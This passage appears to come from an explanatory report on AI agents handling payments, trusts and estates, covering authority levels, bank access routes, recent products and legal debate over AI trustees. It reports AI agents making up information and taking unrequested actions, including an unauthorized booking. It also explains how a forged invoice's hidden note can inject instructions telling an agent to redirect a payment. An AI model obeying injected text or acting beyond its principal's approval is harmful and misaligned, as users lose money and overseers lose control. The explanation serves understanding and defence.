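# Giving AI systems control of money, trusts and inheritance

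## What it means to give an AI system control of money

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through software, such as making a payment. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text, with tools that can open a web browser, search an inbox or submit a payment form. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by this ability to act, explaining that a chatbot can help draft an email, while an agent can in theory read the message, work out a reply and send it. Similarly, an agent with control of money could pay an electricity bill as well as explain it.

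People have long handed financial tasks to machines. A standing order pays the same rent on the same day each month, and trading programs buy and sell under fixed rules. With a language-model agent, the user states a goal in ordinary words and the software chooses the steps. The person or institution the agent acts for is its principal. How much control a principal gives up depends on what the agent is authorized to do and how it technically accesses the money.

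### Five levels of authority

- **See accounts.** The agent can look at balances and transactions and change nothing. It points out to a couple that they are paying for two music subscriptions.
- **Propose an action.** The agent works out a specific step, which a person then carries out. It finds cheaper car insurance and lists what to cancel and what to buy, and the couple make the switch themselves.
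- **Act after approval.** The agent prepares a transaction and completes it once a person agrees. It fills a grocery basket, shows the total of $84 and pays when someone taps "yes".
- **Act alone within limits.** The agent pays without asking, inside boundaries that the principal set beforehand. It settles any utility bill under $200 from one account, and larger bills wait for a person.
- **Hold legal title.** The holder is the owner in the eyes of the law. A grandmother transfers savings to a trustee, whose name then stands on the account and who pays the grandchildren's school fees from it.

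Ordinary property law recognises people and organisations such as companies as owners, but not software, so an AI system cannot reach the last level. It can come close in practice by controlling an asset that somebody else owns or by making the decisions for a company that holds the title.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on agents that trade and pay, divides the range differently, into four levels: advisory, supervised, delegated and fully autonomous. The advisory level covers both seeing and proposing. The other three divide acting within limits by whether people approve exceptions (supervised), review the record occasionally (delegated) or only set goals (fully autonomous). The survey reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for software that holds funds or payment credentials and needs no approval for each transaction. This is a sensible boundary,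 because beyond it nobody looks at a payment before it goes out.

A level describes a system's permissions and indicates little about how capable the model is. OpenAI's ChatGPT is at two levels at once because one feature can only view a user's bank accounts, while another can buy things once the user approves.

### Four routes to the money

The crudest way to give an AI agent control of a bank account is to share the customer's password with it. The agent logs in to the bank's website as the customer and can attempt anything the customer could do there. Because the username and password are valid, the bank has to infer from the device, the network address or the speed of the clicks that software is at work. It can refuse the login, demand a one-time code or hold a suspicious transfer, but it cannot easily give the agent only some of the customer's powers, because the agent has logged in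 as the customer.

Developers have tried to make this route safer. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes a separate credentials store that lets Muse, the company's personal assistant, complete an authorised login without the password passing through the AI model. Muse also ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected inbox, so if a bank emails a code, the customer still has to enter it. These measures keep the password from leaking, but they do not limit what an agent can do once it is logged in.

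A limited data connection gives the agent much less control. An intermediary such as Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to apps, has the customer sign in and choose accounts, then passes copies of the data to the app. According to *Finances in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature that works this way, ChatGPT cannot use the connection to move money, pay bills, make trades, change account settings, or open and close accounts. The bank knows which intermediary is requesting data, controls what it shares, and can cut off access. Some institutions share balances without a full transaction history. Because the connection carries no payments, the remaining risks are to the customer's privacy and the quality of the advice. Some banks want to keep agents at this level. The payments news site The Paypers reported that Citi bars outside agents from logging in to customer accounts but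 still allows read-only sharing with certain providers.

A card token gives the agent a substitute card number. The payment company Stripe supplies one version to Muse through its consumer wallet, Link. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse checks out with a payment method the customer has already saved. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. The bank behind the card sees the merchant and the amount, and can decline the charge like any other. It cannot see the conversation that led to the purchase, so it cannot tell whether the agent bought the right thing. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that fraud systems may also flag legitimate agent purchases, leading to declines or cancellations.

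An AI system with a crypto private key can transfer assets without going through a bank. A private key is a secret number that lets whoever holds it transfer a crypto asset. Mao and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the language model controls private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign. The household's bank may notice money going to a crypto exchange, but it cannot see or stop what happens to the money after that. If the owner keeps the key personally, which is called self-custody, no exchange can intervene either. Any spending limit has to be built into the wallet before the transfer happens.

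This route suits payments between machines. Under x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase started, an agent can pay for a web resource without a person taking part. The agent requests the resource, the server replies with a "payment required" code and machine-readable instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request.

### From "pay my bills" to a payment

Suppose a user types "pay my bills" in a week when a $140 electricity bill and a $900 credit-card balance fall due. The agent's software passes the request to the model along with standing instructions, a list of available tools and whatever it has stored about the user. The model plans to find the bills, check the due dates and the bank balance, and then pay. The plan can already contain an error, because "pay" might mean the whole $900 or the $35 minimum. Unless the software is designed to make the model ask the user,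 the agent pays whichever amount the model guesses.

The agent then carries out the plan in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result comes back as text that the model uses to write its next request. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit research centre FinRegLab, describes several reasoning methods that help agents break up a task in this way and adjust to new information. To find the bills, the agent might search an inbox, open the electricity company's website and check a bank feed. It can miss a paper bill or pick up last month's. The bank feed may also be misleading. OpenAI warns that transfers, reimbursements and duplicate pending transactions can be included in a user's spending figures, and an agent that budgets from such figures will misjudge what the household can afford.

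An outsider can interfere at the same stage through prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI agent will read it in order to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. A forged invoice might include a note in tiny print, addressed to any AI assistant, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. This can work because the user's request and the invoice's contents both reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from information.

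Next the model writes the payment instruction, which specifies the payee, amount, source account and date. It can get a digit wrong or enter the same bill twice. A conventional fraud-screening model returns the same score for the same data, but Quick and colleagues point out that generative models sample from probability distributions, so identical inputs can produce different outputs. Past correct payments are therefore less reassuring than they would be with older software, and an agent that paid the right amount in March may not do so in April.

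Before money moves, software outside the model may check the instruction against the user's permissions, and the user may see a confirmation screen. The user can catch an error there only if the screen shows it and they read it. For example, "$140 to City Electric" looks correct even if the money would go to a thief's account.

Then the payment goes out, and the network accepts or declines it. If the connection fails before an answer arrives, the agent may try again and pay twice. According to OpenAI, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, approving a payment does not necessarily mean that the shop has accepted the order. The agent's closing message can also be wrong, and a user who reads "all bills paid" has little reason to look for the one that failed.

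### Trusts, estates and hired agents

All of this assumes that the principal is alive and able to check the AI system's work. In inheritance there is often no such person, and the law has long had roles for managing money in these cases.

In a trust, a trustee legally holds and manages property for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. The person who sets up the trust is the settlor. If a grandmother gives $200,000 to her son to hold for her two grandchildren's education, she is the settlor, he is the trustee and the grandchildren are the beneficiaries. The account is in his name, but he may not spend the money on himself. The trust document may also give him discretion, the power to choose which grandchild receives money, when and how much.

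An executor, whom Ontario calls an estate trustee, collects a dead person's property, pays the debts and distributes the rest. A power of attorney is a document in which a person authorises someone else to act for her. Some powers of attorney continue after she loses the capacity to decide for herself, but all end at her death. People in all these positions owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the person whose affairs they control. A trustee would breach this duty by putting the trust's money into a fund because it secretly paid him a commission. OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary and that users are responsible for their own financial decisions.

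A hired agent, such as a bookkeeper or an estate agent, usually manages property that still belongs to the client, who can give new orders, ask for an explanation or end the arrangement. A trustee legally owns the property and follows the trust document. The beneficiaries cannot ordinarily give the trustee day-to-day orders, and the settlor, who created the trust, cannot take the money back without having kept a power to revoke it. A hired agent's authority normally ends when the client dies, but a trust can run for decades after the settlor's death, which is often why people create one.

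The word "agent" in "AI agent" is an engineering term and confers no legal status. Even so, the products now on sale are much more like hired agents than trustees, because their main safeguard is a principal who reviews and approves actions on a screen. In a trust, the settlor may be dead and the beneficiary may be a young child, so neither could give that approval. Extending these products from household payments to trusts therefore means finding someone else to approve their actions or going without approval.

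### What the products could do by late 2026

In 2025 the developers were cautious. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched that year, required the user's approval for purchases, and Quick and colleagues report that OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a preview on 15 May that gave ChatGPT access to account data for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI extended the feature to Plus subscribers on 25 June and later to free users in the United States, but it could still only view accounts and offer suggestions.

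Meta launched its assistant Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the assistant runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud, can fill out forms and negotiate for the user, and keeps working after the user closes the app. A second program on the same machine, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse waits for the user's consent before it makes a purchase or sends an email, and it keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do. Muse reached the UK in November, when Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) listed Link and Shopify's Shop Pay as ways to pay.

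Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase. For other tasks, Meta lets users grant standing permission and choose how long it lasts. This distinction matters because Meta also advertises Muse for lowering bills and selling cars, which aren't clearly purchases but where a bad deal would still cost the user money.

These are a company's descriptions of its own product, and early reports from users are less favourable. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reported on 20 November that Meta employees had told the company that the agent made up information and took actions they had not requested. These complaints don't establish an error rate, but they are evidence against assuming that a written approval rule stops every unwanted action.

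OpenAI followed on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which pays through "dots", the company's personal agents. The user adds a card once, reviews the items, total and card before each purchase, and passes a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents this as the first wallet to combine hidden card details with a security check on every purchase. Link already hid the card from Muse and had users approve each total in the chat, but it did not require a scan, so the claim depends on the security check. Wallet opened only to US Pro subscribers. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains that OpenAI expects users eventually to pre-approve purchases by spending limit, category or period. The first release left that out, so both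 companies' consumer products still required approval for each purchase.

Business products were moving in the same direction. Intuit built Muse into QuickBooks, its accounting software for small firms. In *How Meta's Muse aids Intuit's push into small business banking*, Adams (2026) describes the aim as giving entrepreneurs fast access to financial services and payments. Agents that act alone were more common in crypto. Mao and colleagues cite over $3 million in transactions between agents on one platform, Virtuals, without escrow or verification. The figure was unaudited, and they treat it as a rough indication.

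Very few people were using agents to buy things yet. Dellinger reports in *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet* that agents placed four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats orders in the last week of October, out of roughly 320 million rides and deliveries, or fewer than two per million. People are therefore debating how much authority agents should have with very little experience of using them.

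### Three views of how much authority to give

One view is that an AI system may decide what to do with money, at least where it would do the job better or more cheaply than the people available. A second is that a person must decide, and the system may only inform, propose and carry out what that person has approved. A third is that the system may act alone, but only within limits enforced outside the model, for instance by a mandate, which is a recorded instruction stating what the system may pay, to whom, up to what amount and until when.

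People disagree about how much authority to give AI agents partly because they disagree about facts. Those who expect agents to make few mistakes, and banks to catch or reverse them, will grant more authority than those who expect neither. Loyalty is a separate question, because an accurate agent could still steer its user towards whatever profits its developer. Another is how a trustee should choose when one grandchild needs money for medical treatment and the other for university. It is unclear what a correct answer would be, or whether software should give it. Whoever grants the authority also has to settle whether the user, bank, merchant or developer pays for a loss.

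## The case for letting AI systems decide

The case for letting an AI system decide is easiest to make when people are using their own money. An adult may leave her savings in a poor account, hand them to a stockbroker or give them away, so she can reasonably argue that she should also be allowed to let software manage them. Some legal scholars go further and argue that an AI system could be a trustee, making decisions for beneficiaries who did not choose it.

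### An account holder's own agent

In late October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks defended account holders' choice to use AI agents. He was responding to reports on 22 October, described in IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, that some agents had contacted bank call centres or appeared to act without their users' instructions. The reports did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. In a post reproduced in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), Sacks wrote that most of the activity appeared to come from customers who had deliberately shared their passwords with agents. He thought this might break a bank's terms but did not consider it an attack, and he wanted banks to "support user-directed agents". He pointed to American Express, whose connection to Muse lets customers grant, limit and revoke access.

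Sacks was more cautious about timing. He called read-only access a sensible interim step and said full power to act with a customer's password was in "a different risk category". His argument supports the customer's right to choose an agent but leaves open how soon that agent should move money on its own.

An AI agent could earn people more interest by moving their idle cash to accounts with higher rates. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了* describes a note of 27 September 2026 by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo Global Management. He listed 11 accounts at online banks and financial technology companies that paid between 3.3% and 5% a year, while the average US checking account paid 0.1%. A customer who moved $10,000 from an average checking account to one of the 11 would earn an extra $320 to $490 before tax over a year, if the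 rates didn't change.

She still has bills to pay, so the agent cannot move all her money. The newsletter essay *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium* gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to keep $1,000 in checking, move the rest into savings and top up checking when it runs low. With $9,000 in the better account, her gain falls to between $288 and $441. She could make these transfers herself, but she would have to keep watching the balance, which software can check every day at almost no cost.

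Some companies already sell this service. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* describes Rivo, a San Francisco company whose software moves idle balances into US Treasury bills and brings the money back in time to pay the customer's bills. It was unclear whether Muse could do the same, because it reads account data through Plaid, and Plaid's announcement does not mention moving money between banks.

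The gain would cover a few late fees but not a serious mistake. If the agent sent the $9,000 to a thief and the customer could not recover it, she would lose 20 to 31 years' worth of extra interest. The argument for letting the agent act alone therefore depends on such losses being very rare or on someone else paying for them.

### What the banks would lose

*Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten*, from the German crypto news site BTC-ECHO, gives the title of Slok's warning about banks as "Is an agentic bank run coming?" In an ordinary bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they fear the bank will fail. Slok's agents would withdraw it from healthy banks because another account paid more. Banks lend deposits at higher rates than they pay for them, and he warned that if every household used such agents, banks could lose much of the cheap money that funds their loans.

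Customers of three banks, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, earn nothing on roughly $1.6 trillion of deposits. PYMNTS credits this figure to the Financial Times. The Argentine business site iProfesional's *Agentes de IA que asisten a ahorristas podrían costarle a los bancos* puts these deposits at 16% of the three banks' liabilities and calculates that paying 3% interest on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, almost half of their combined profits. Press accounts often set these numbers beside Slok's warning, but the calculation does not appear to be his. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) gives the $47 billion separately, as "one estimate".

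iProfesional also estimates what cheap deposits are worth to the whole industry. When one US bank buys another, it typically values such deposits at 2% to 3% of the balances. Across the $20 trillion in US bank deposits, that comes to about $500 billion, or a tenth of the banks' stock market value.

Both calculations assume that all of the money starts earning close to a market rate, which is unlikely. People keep spare cash for emergencies and automatic payments, as iProfesional points out, and many will hesitate to give a technology company control of it. In *Meta's AI bot won't revolutionise your finances*, the columnist Paul J. Davies also expects caution and inertia to be hard to overcome.

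Evidence from China suggests that savers' inertia can disappear quickly when switching becomes easy. According to *The End of the Inertia Premium*, savers there knew before 2013 that they could earn more outside their banks, but they moved their money in large numbers only when a fund named Yu'e Bao let them do it with one tap in an app they already had. A third or more of the population eventually used the fund, and banks' profit margins came under pressure.

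Raisin, a marketplace for savings accounts, has placed more than $80 billion with over 250 partner banks, PYMNTS reports. Because the money goes to other banks, the banking system keeps the deposits but pays more for them. Banks that relied on customers not looking around lose, and borrowers may lose too if banks pass on the higher cost.

Sudden movements of deposits are more dangerous than gradual ones. The Bloomberg editorial *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) notes that Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in one day in 2023, when people were still ordering the withdrawals. Quick and colleagues warn that many agents reacting to the same market signal at once could cause similar runs. A European Central Bank research bulletin, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), tested the idea in simulations. Programs that learned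 by trial and error coordinated well but were prone to extreme behaviour resembling a bank run. Large language models were less prone to it, but their behaviour varied unpredictably. The language models' results are mildly reassuring about assistants such as Muse, though a simulation cannot show what millions of them would do with real savings.

Defenders of the agents reply that customers are owed the better rate. The consulting firm McKinsey writes in *The end of inertia* that banks' margin comes from the difference between what customers could do with their money and what they actually do. "Owed" overstates the point, since a bank legally owes only the interest it has agreed to pay. But the customer is free to withdraw her money, and the bank's need for cheap funding is a weak reason for her to give up $300 a year.

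JPMorgan's own plans weaken the funding objection further. The bank is developing Smart Cash, a tool that, according to PYMNTS, automatically moves clients' money between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products. National Law Review reports that the bank also bars outside agents from acting inside customer accounts, citing the danger of "rogue agents". The bank evidently accepts automatic transfers to better-paying products when it controls the software. Its security concern may still be justified, but it is separate from the argument about deposits.

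Even so, a customer could get the better rate and still approve each transfer, as Yu'e Bao's users did by tapping a screen. Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the estate-planning software company Wealth.com, partly agrees with the defenders. He told The Daily Upside in *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that most people would use an agent to find the best yield if they easily could, and that banks profit from the difficulty. But he wants a person to approve any movement of money. Approving one large transfer takes seconds. Full autonomy saves real effort only when the agent makes many small transfers, and mistakes on those lose the least money.

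### AI systems as trustees and directors

An AI trustee needs a stronger justification than an AI agent managing a person's own account. The account holder can dismiss the agent, but a child whose school fees come from a trust did not choose the trustee and usually cannot dismiss it.

Anselmo Reyes makes the most direct case in *Trust Law and AI* (2024). He argues that AI could be "an acceptable trustee" of an express trust, one that someone sets up deliberately. He rejects the idea that discretionary trusts are unsuited to AI, so on his view software could not only keep the accounts but also decide which grandchild receives money. He sees more difficulty with constructive trusts, which courts impose on people who hold property they should not keep, but thinks legal reform may solve it.

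Reyes would have people supervise the software. Lloyd Brown reports in *AI and trusteeship* (2025) that Reyes would appoint human "protectors" to assist the AI and use contractual remedies for programming errors. Brown rejects AI trustees, mainly because he believes a trustee's choices require human judgement.

*Artificial Fiduciaries* (Zhaoyi Li, 2024) is mainly about company boards. Companies appoint independent directors to oversee managers, but Li argues that term limits, outside audits and fuller disclosure have failed to make those directors truly independent. An AI director would have no friendship with the chief executive to protect. Li would give it duties of care and loyalty similar to a human director's, with some differences because it is software.

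Li answers the objection that software has no conscience by citing the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argued that society needs compassionate judgement rather than compassionate judges. By that standard, an AI fiduciary should be judged on whether it achieves the role's legal purpose. A grandchild who receives the right amount for medical treatment is no worse off because the trustee felt nothing. Li and her critics disagree mainly on this point, because someone who thinks a beneficiary is also entitled to a person's honest consideration will not accept a good result as enough.

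Li accepts that artificial fiduciaries struggle with complex ethical dilemmas and lack social capital, the relationships and standing that help a director get things done. Their reasoning may also be opaque, and they could become "super directors" who dominate the board because they seem objective. She therefore wants them to work alongside people, and expects the combination to have fewer faults than human directors alone. Her argument is harder to extend to trusts, because an AI could be the sole trustee, with no human colleagues to outvote it.

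In *On Fiduciary Relationship with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020), Aleksei Gudkov argues that a person can create a conditional fiduciary relationship with an autonomous AI system, either by recognising it unilaterally or by consenting to its authority. He acknowledges that the system cannot sue or be sued unless the law recognises it as a legal person. Without that recognition, a settlor could declare that her software owed her grandchildren a duty of loyalty, but they could not sue it.

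### Why an AI trustee might do better

Cost matters most for small trusts. Suppose a trust company charges at least $5,000 a year. That is 0.25% of a $2 million trust but 2.5% of the grandmother's $200,000, enough to use up much of its investment earnings. Software that did most of the work for $500 would make professional management affordable to many more families. John Lightbourne (2017) made a similar argument about financial advice in *Algorithms & Fiduciaries*. He expected machine learning to cut costs and open the market to people on lower incomes.

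Lightbourne also expected advice to be available at any hour, and constant attention would be useful in a trust. Brown describes an English case reported in 1993, *Nestlé v National Westminster Bank*, in which a bank acting as trustee misunderstood its investment powers and failed to review the trust's investments. Software could have checked them every day, though it might still have misread the trust document and repeated the mistake at each check.

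Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. Two human trustees may treat similar requests differently, and the same trustee may be more generous on a good day. A program that follows fixed rules avoids this, but a language model may not, because its answers to the same request can vary. A settlor who wants consistency might do better with written rules, or with a program that imitates her own past choices, than with a general assistant.

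Software also has no debts to pay and no relatives to favour, so it has no personal reason to take the trust's money. But its developer may have an interest in where the money goes. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) warn that many AI systems have built-in conflicts of interest that subtly benefit their creators or funders at users' expense. An AI trustee that steered every trust it managed towards its developer's investment fund could do more damage than one dishonest family trustee.

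The importance of these advantages depends on how often human trustees, executors and carers steal or waste the money they control. Reyes and Li argue mainly from the known weaknesses of human fiduciaries rather than from a measured rate of loss. That rate would be hard to measure because the victim may be a young child or have dementia, and the settlor may be dead. Official counts of complaints and convictions miss any theft that nobody notices. Without that rate, the claim that an AI trustee would be safer than a human one remains a reasonable hypothesis.

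### Whom a beneficiary could sue

A beneficiary can sue a human trustee for losses caused by a breach of duty, and the trustee may have to pay personally. Reyes's protectors and contracts would have to provide a comparable remedy.

If a programming error makes the software pay the same school fees twice, the trust could claim the loss from the developer, provided the contract allows it. A bad choice is harder to deal with. Suppose the software pays for one grandchild's university course but refuses to pay for the other's medical treatment. If the software worked as the developer promised, nobody has broken the contract. A court could still examine whether a human trustee had considered the right things.

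The grandchild may be unable to enforce the contract, because under the traditional common-law rule only the parties to a contract can do so. Many jurisdictions allow exceptions, and a careful settlor could have the contract name her grandchildren, but she would have to arrange this while she was alive and get much better terms than OpenAI gives ordinary consumers.

A trust protector gives beneficiaries a person to complain to. Foley's *Ten Minute Interview Use of Trust Protectors in Trust Instruments* (2026) describes a protector as an appointed adviser, often a lawyer or accountant, who oversees the trust and intervenes to make sure that it honours the settlor's intentions. Whether a beneficiary can sue the protector depends on local law. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* reports that 47 US states allow directed trusts, in which someone other than the trustee controls particular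 decisions. In many places that person need not be a fiduciary, and the trustee is not liable for following their instructions. Texas, however, treats such advisers as fiduciaries whatever the trust document says, although the trustee normally has no duty to monitor them, according to Perrin Clark (2025) in *Private Wealth 2025*.

Even a protector with full legal liability needs time to do the job. The law firm ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) describes one person nominally supervising 10,000 accounts managed by an AI system, and concludes that this person exercises effectively no judgement over any single decision. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the supervisor would have 12 minutes a year for each account. Spending several hours on each trust would make the supervision real, but would also bring back much of the cost the software was supposed to remove.

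Human trustees can be difficult to hold responsible too. The claimant in the *Nestlé* case lost because she could not prove that the bank's failures had caused an actual loss. English trustees do not generally have to disclose their reasons for a discretionary decision, so their decisions can be as opaque as software's. According to FFI Practitioner, Delaware lets a trust document excuse trustees for everything short of "wilful misconduct", which the state defines very narrowly. Some beneficiaries would therefore give up less legal protection by accepting an AI trustee than the ordinary rule on trustee liability suggests.

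A company that is legally responsible for the software would be a better substitute than a protector with a contract. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, William Marks places fiduciary duties on the deployer, the business that uses the AI system. This would also partly meet Robert Rhee's objection, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, that nothing should run a firm if the law cannot subject it to duty and accountability. A trust company could hold legal title, let software make the decisions and accept liability for them as if its own staff had made them. The beneficiaries could then sue a defendant that has money. But the company would be the trustee in law, so the software would not be the AI trustee that Reyes describes. A company that had to pay for the software's bad decisions would also have good reason to employ people to check them, and their salaries would reduce the savings from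 using software.

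## The case for leaving decisions to a person

Although Brown rejects AI trustees, he expects human trustees to find AI useful. Software may do what he calls operational work, such as keeping records, monitoring investments and calculating each beneficiary's share, but it may not exercise a trustee's discretion. In the grandmother's trust, software could add up the school fees and remind her son when they fall due, but he would have to decide whether to pay for the older grandchild's gap year.

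Brown gives a legal and a moral reason for leaving a trustee's decisions to a person. The law assumes that anyone who takes over part of a trustee's job is a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can hold duties and appear in court, and software is not a legal person. He also believes that a trustee's choices need a human conscience. Parliament could remove the legal obstacle by passing a statute, but that would not answer his moral objection.

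### An English trustee's duties

English trustees once had to do almost everything themselves, but modern trusts often need specialists, so the Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees appoint agents. Brown sets out the conditions in *Artificial intelligence & Trusts and Trustees*. Section 11 allows trustees to authorise "any person" to carry out functions they may delegate. Section 22 requires them to review the arrangement and step in where appropriate. Section 23 protects them from liability for an agent's mistakes if they chose and supervised the agent carefully.

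Suppose the grandmother's son lives in England and hires a stockbroker. He checks her record and reads her reports, but she makes a careless investment and the trust loses £10,000. Section 23 protects him, and the trust may be able to recover the money from her. If he had followed an AI system's recommendation instead, section 23 would not protect him, because there would be no agent, and he would have to show that his own decision was reasonable. A stockbroker who uses AI is still an agent, so the son would keep his protection if she used it. On this reading, English law allows trustees to use AI as long as a person or company is accountable for what it does.

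Some decisions must stay with the trustee even when the agent is human. Section 11 does not allow trustees of a private trust to let an agent decide whether or how to distribute the trust's assets, so the son could not use it to pass the gap-year decision to his stockbroker either.

Section 1 requires a trustee to use the care and skill that are reasonable in the circumstances, and sets a higher standard for professionals. Brown traces the general standard to *Speight v Gaunt* (1883), which compared a trustee with an ordinary prudent man of business managing similar affairs of his own. A trust company would therefore find it harder than the son would to justify relying on a faulty AI tool.

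The rules on investment are more specific. Trustees can generally invest as if they owned the assets outright, but under section 4 they must consider whether the investments suit the trust and are properly diversified, and review them from time to time. Section 5 usually requires them to take proper advice first. Brown says an AI system's advice would not count, because an adviser needs a licence under financial services law. The Act itself requires only a person whom the trustee reasonably believes to be qualified, but software is not a person under either test. The son could still use an AI system to compare funds before speaking to an adviser. Brown worries about trustees who skip the adviser, because a program designed for short-term growth may put too much of the money into a few shares.

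### When the highest offer is the wrong one

Brown uses *Buttle v Saunders*, an English case from 1950, to show why selling property takes judgement. The court held that trustees have an overriding duty to get the best price, but accepted that they may sometimes reasonably refuse a higher offer. For example, the sale might collapse because the higher bidder is short of money.

A trust selling a house might have one offer of £500,000 in cash and another of £510,000 from a buyer who may fail to get a loan. If the loan falls through, the trust will have to sell later for £470,000. The higher offer is worth more on average only if the chance of failure is below one in four. If the chance is one in three, that offer is worth about £497,000 on average.

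A program told to find the highest offer would choose the £510,000. A better program would estimate the risk and make the same calculation, so this example shows the danger of a badly chosen goal more than a permanent limit on software. Brown's other reasons for refusing an offer are harder to quantify. A sale to one bidder might damage the trust's reputation or go against the settlor's wishes. Someone has to decide how much money those considerations are worth, and the beneficiaries bear the cost.

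The case left trustees little room to act on their conscience. The trustees involved wanted to honour an informal agreement with an earlier, lower bidder, and the judge ruled against them.

Brown's account of another case, *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987), relies more heavily on what AI cannot do. A trust held almost all the shares, worth about £3 million, in a company that owned a luxury hotel in Torquay. A man entitled to 46/80 (57.5%) of the holding asked the trustees to transfer his shares to him. They would have given him control of the company, and because buyers pay extra for control, he would have received more than 46/80 of the total value. So the court required a sale on the open market instead.

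Brown thinks current AI cannot reason this way, but he cites no test of it. The extra value of a controlling stake is a textbook idea that a language model might well point out. His legal argument, that the grandchildren can take the son to court if he misjudges a sale, does not depend on whether software would have done better.

### The American rule on delegating investment

American law may come closer to accepting software as a trustee's agent. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act is a model law on trust investments, and the US Supreme Court noted in 2008 that 44 states and the District of Columbia had adopted versions of it. Section 9 lets a trustee delegate investment, but the trustee must choose the agent with care, define the agent's task to fit the trust's purposes, and check the agent's work periodically.

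In *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, a Louisiana State University law review article, Palkowski applies this rule to AI. Before choosing a program, a trustee might examine its past results, its data sources and the vendor's conflicts of interest. The trustee would then write down which assets the program may buy and how much risk it may take, but would still make major decisions, such as changing the investment aims. Later, the trustee would review updates to the model as well as the returns.

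Palkowski concludes that AI systems can "likely" be permissible agents if trustees follow this procedure. The Act does not define "agent", and he finds no state or federal statute that categorically rules AI out. He adds that courts have examined how well trustees chose and supervised their agents rather than what kind of agent they used.

None of the decisions Palkowski relies on appears to have involved software as the agent, and the Act gives agents a duty of reasonable care, which software cannot owe. A Pennsylvania court held in 2005 that fiduciaries who delegate properly are not responsible for the agent's investment decisions. If software counted as an agent, a careful trustee could escape liability for the software's mistakes, and the beneficiaries would have no agent to sue. Palkowski avoids this result by calling AI a tool and leaving ultimate responsibility with the trustee, but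 then the program is not an agent in the sense that matters most to the beneficiaries. It would be simpler to treat the company that supplies the program as the agent.

His conclusion covers only investment. He notes that trustees should not delegate core discretionary decisions, especially about who receives money, so he and Brown would both leave the gap year to the son. Palkowski also thinks that relying on automation without meaningful review would breach section 9. He warns that because many AI systems are opaque, a trustee may find it hard to prove that she chose one carefully. Tracz (2026), in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule*, argues that a trustee who hires an investment agent needs to know whether that agent uses AI. A trustee therefore cannot avoid these questions by hiring a human adviser.

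### Why an AI system cannot be an estate trustee in Ontario

Ontario law does not allow an AI system to serve as an estate trustee. *Robo-Executor*, an article from the Ontario law firm Hull & Hull, cites the province's Legislation Act, whose definition of a "person" covers human beings and corporations but not AI systems. The job also involves things that software cannot legally do, such as swearing an affidavit (a written statement made under oath), answering questions under oath and accepting liability.

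These requirements matter when a family disagrees. Two sisters might believe that the trustee of their father's estate sold their father's car to a friend for too little. A court can question the trustee under oath and order him to make up the difference. An AI system could produce a record of the sale and an explanation, but it could not be prosecuted for perjury and would have no money of its own to repay the loss.

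Hull & Hull also argues that estate trustees need empathy and cultural awareness to interpret unclear clauses and settle family disputes. These qualities are useful, but they cannot explain the legal rule, because a corporation has no feelings and still counts as a person. Its employees supply the judgement, and it can be liable for their mistakes.

Hull & Hull says software could draft probate forms, track tax deadlines and prepare the accounts that an estate trustee submits to a court for approval. The firm accepts that legislators might one day create "digital trustees", but they would have to rewrite the rules on liability, privacy and fiduciary standards.

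Brown describes Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which responsibility for accidents passes from drivers to insurers, software developers and manufacturers while a vehicle is driving itself. Parliament could do something similar for trusts, so accountability does not strictly require a human decision-maker. But the Act supports Brown's view that somebody must answer for the machine. Its approach would also be harder to apply to trustees' discretion, because a crash is plainly a failure, while two careful trustees could reach opposite decisions about funding a gap year and both act properly.

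### The banks' restrictions in October 2026

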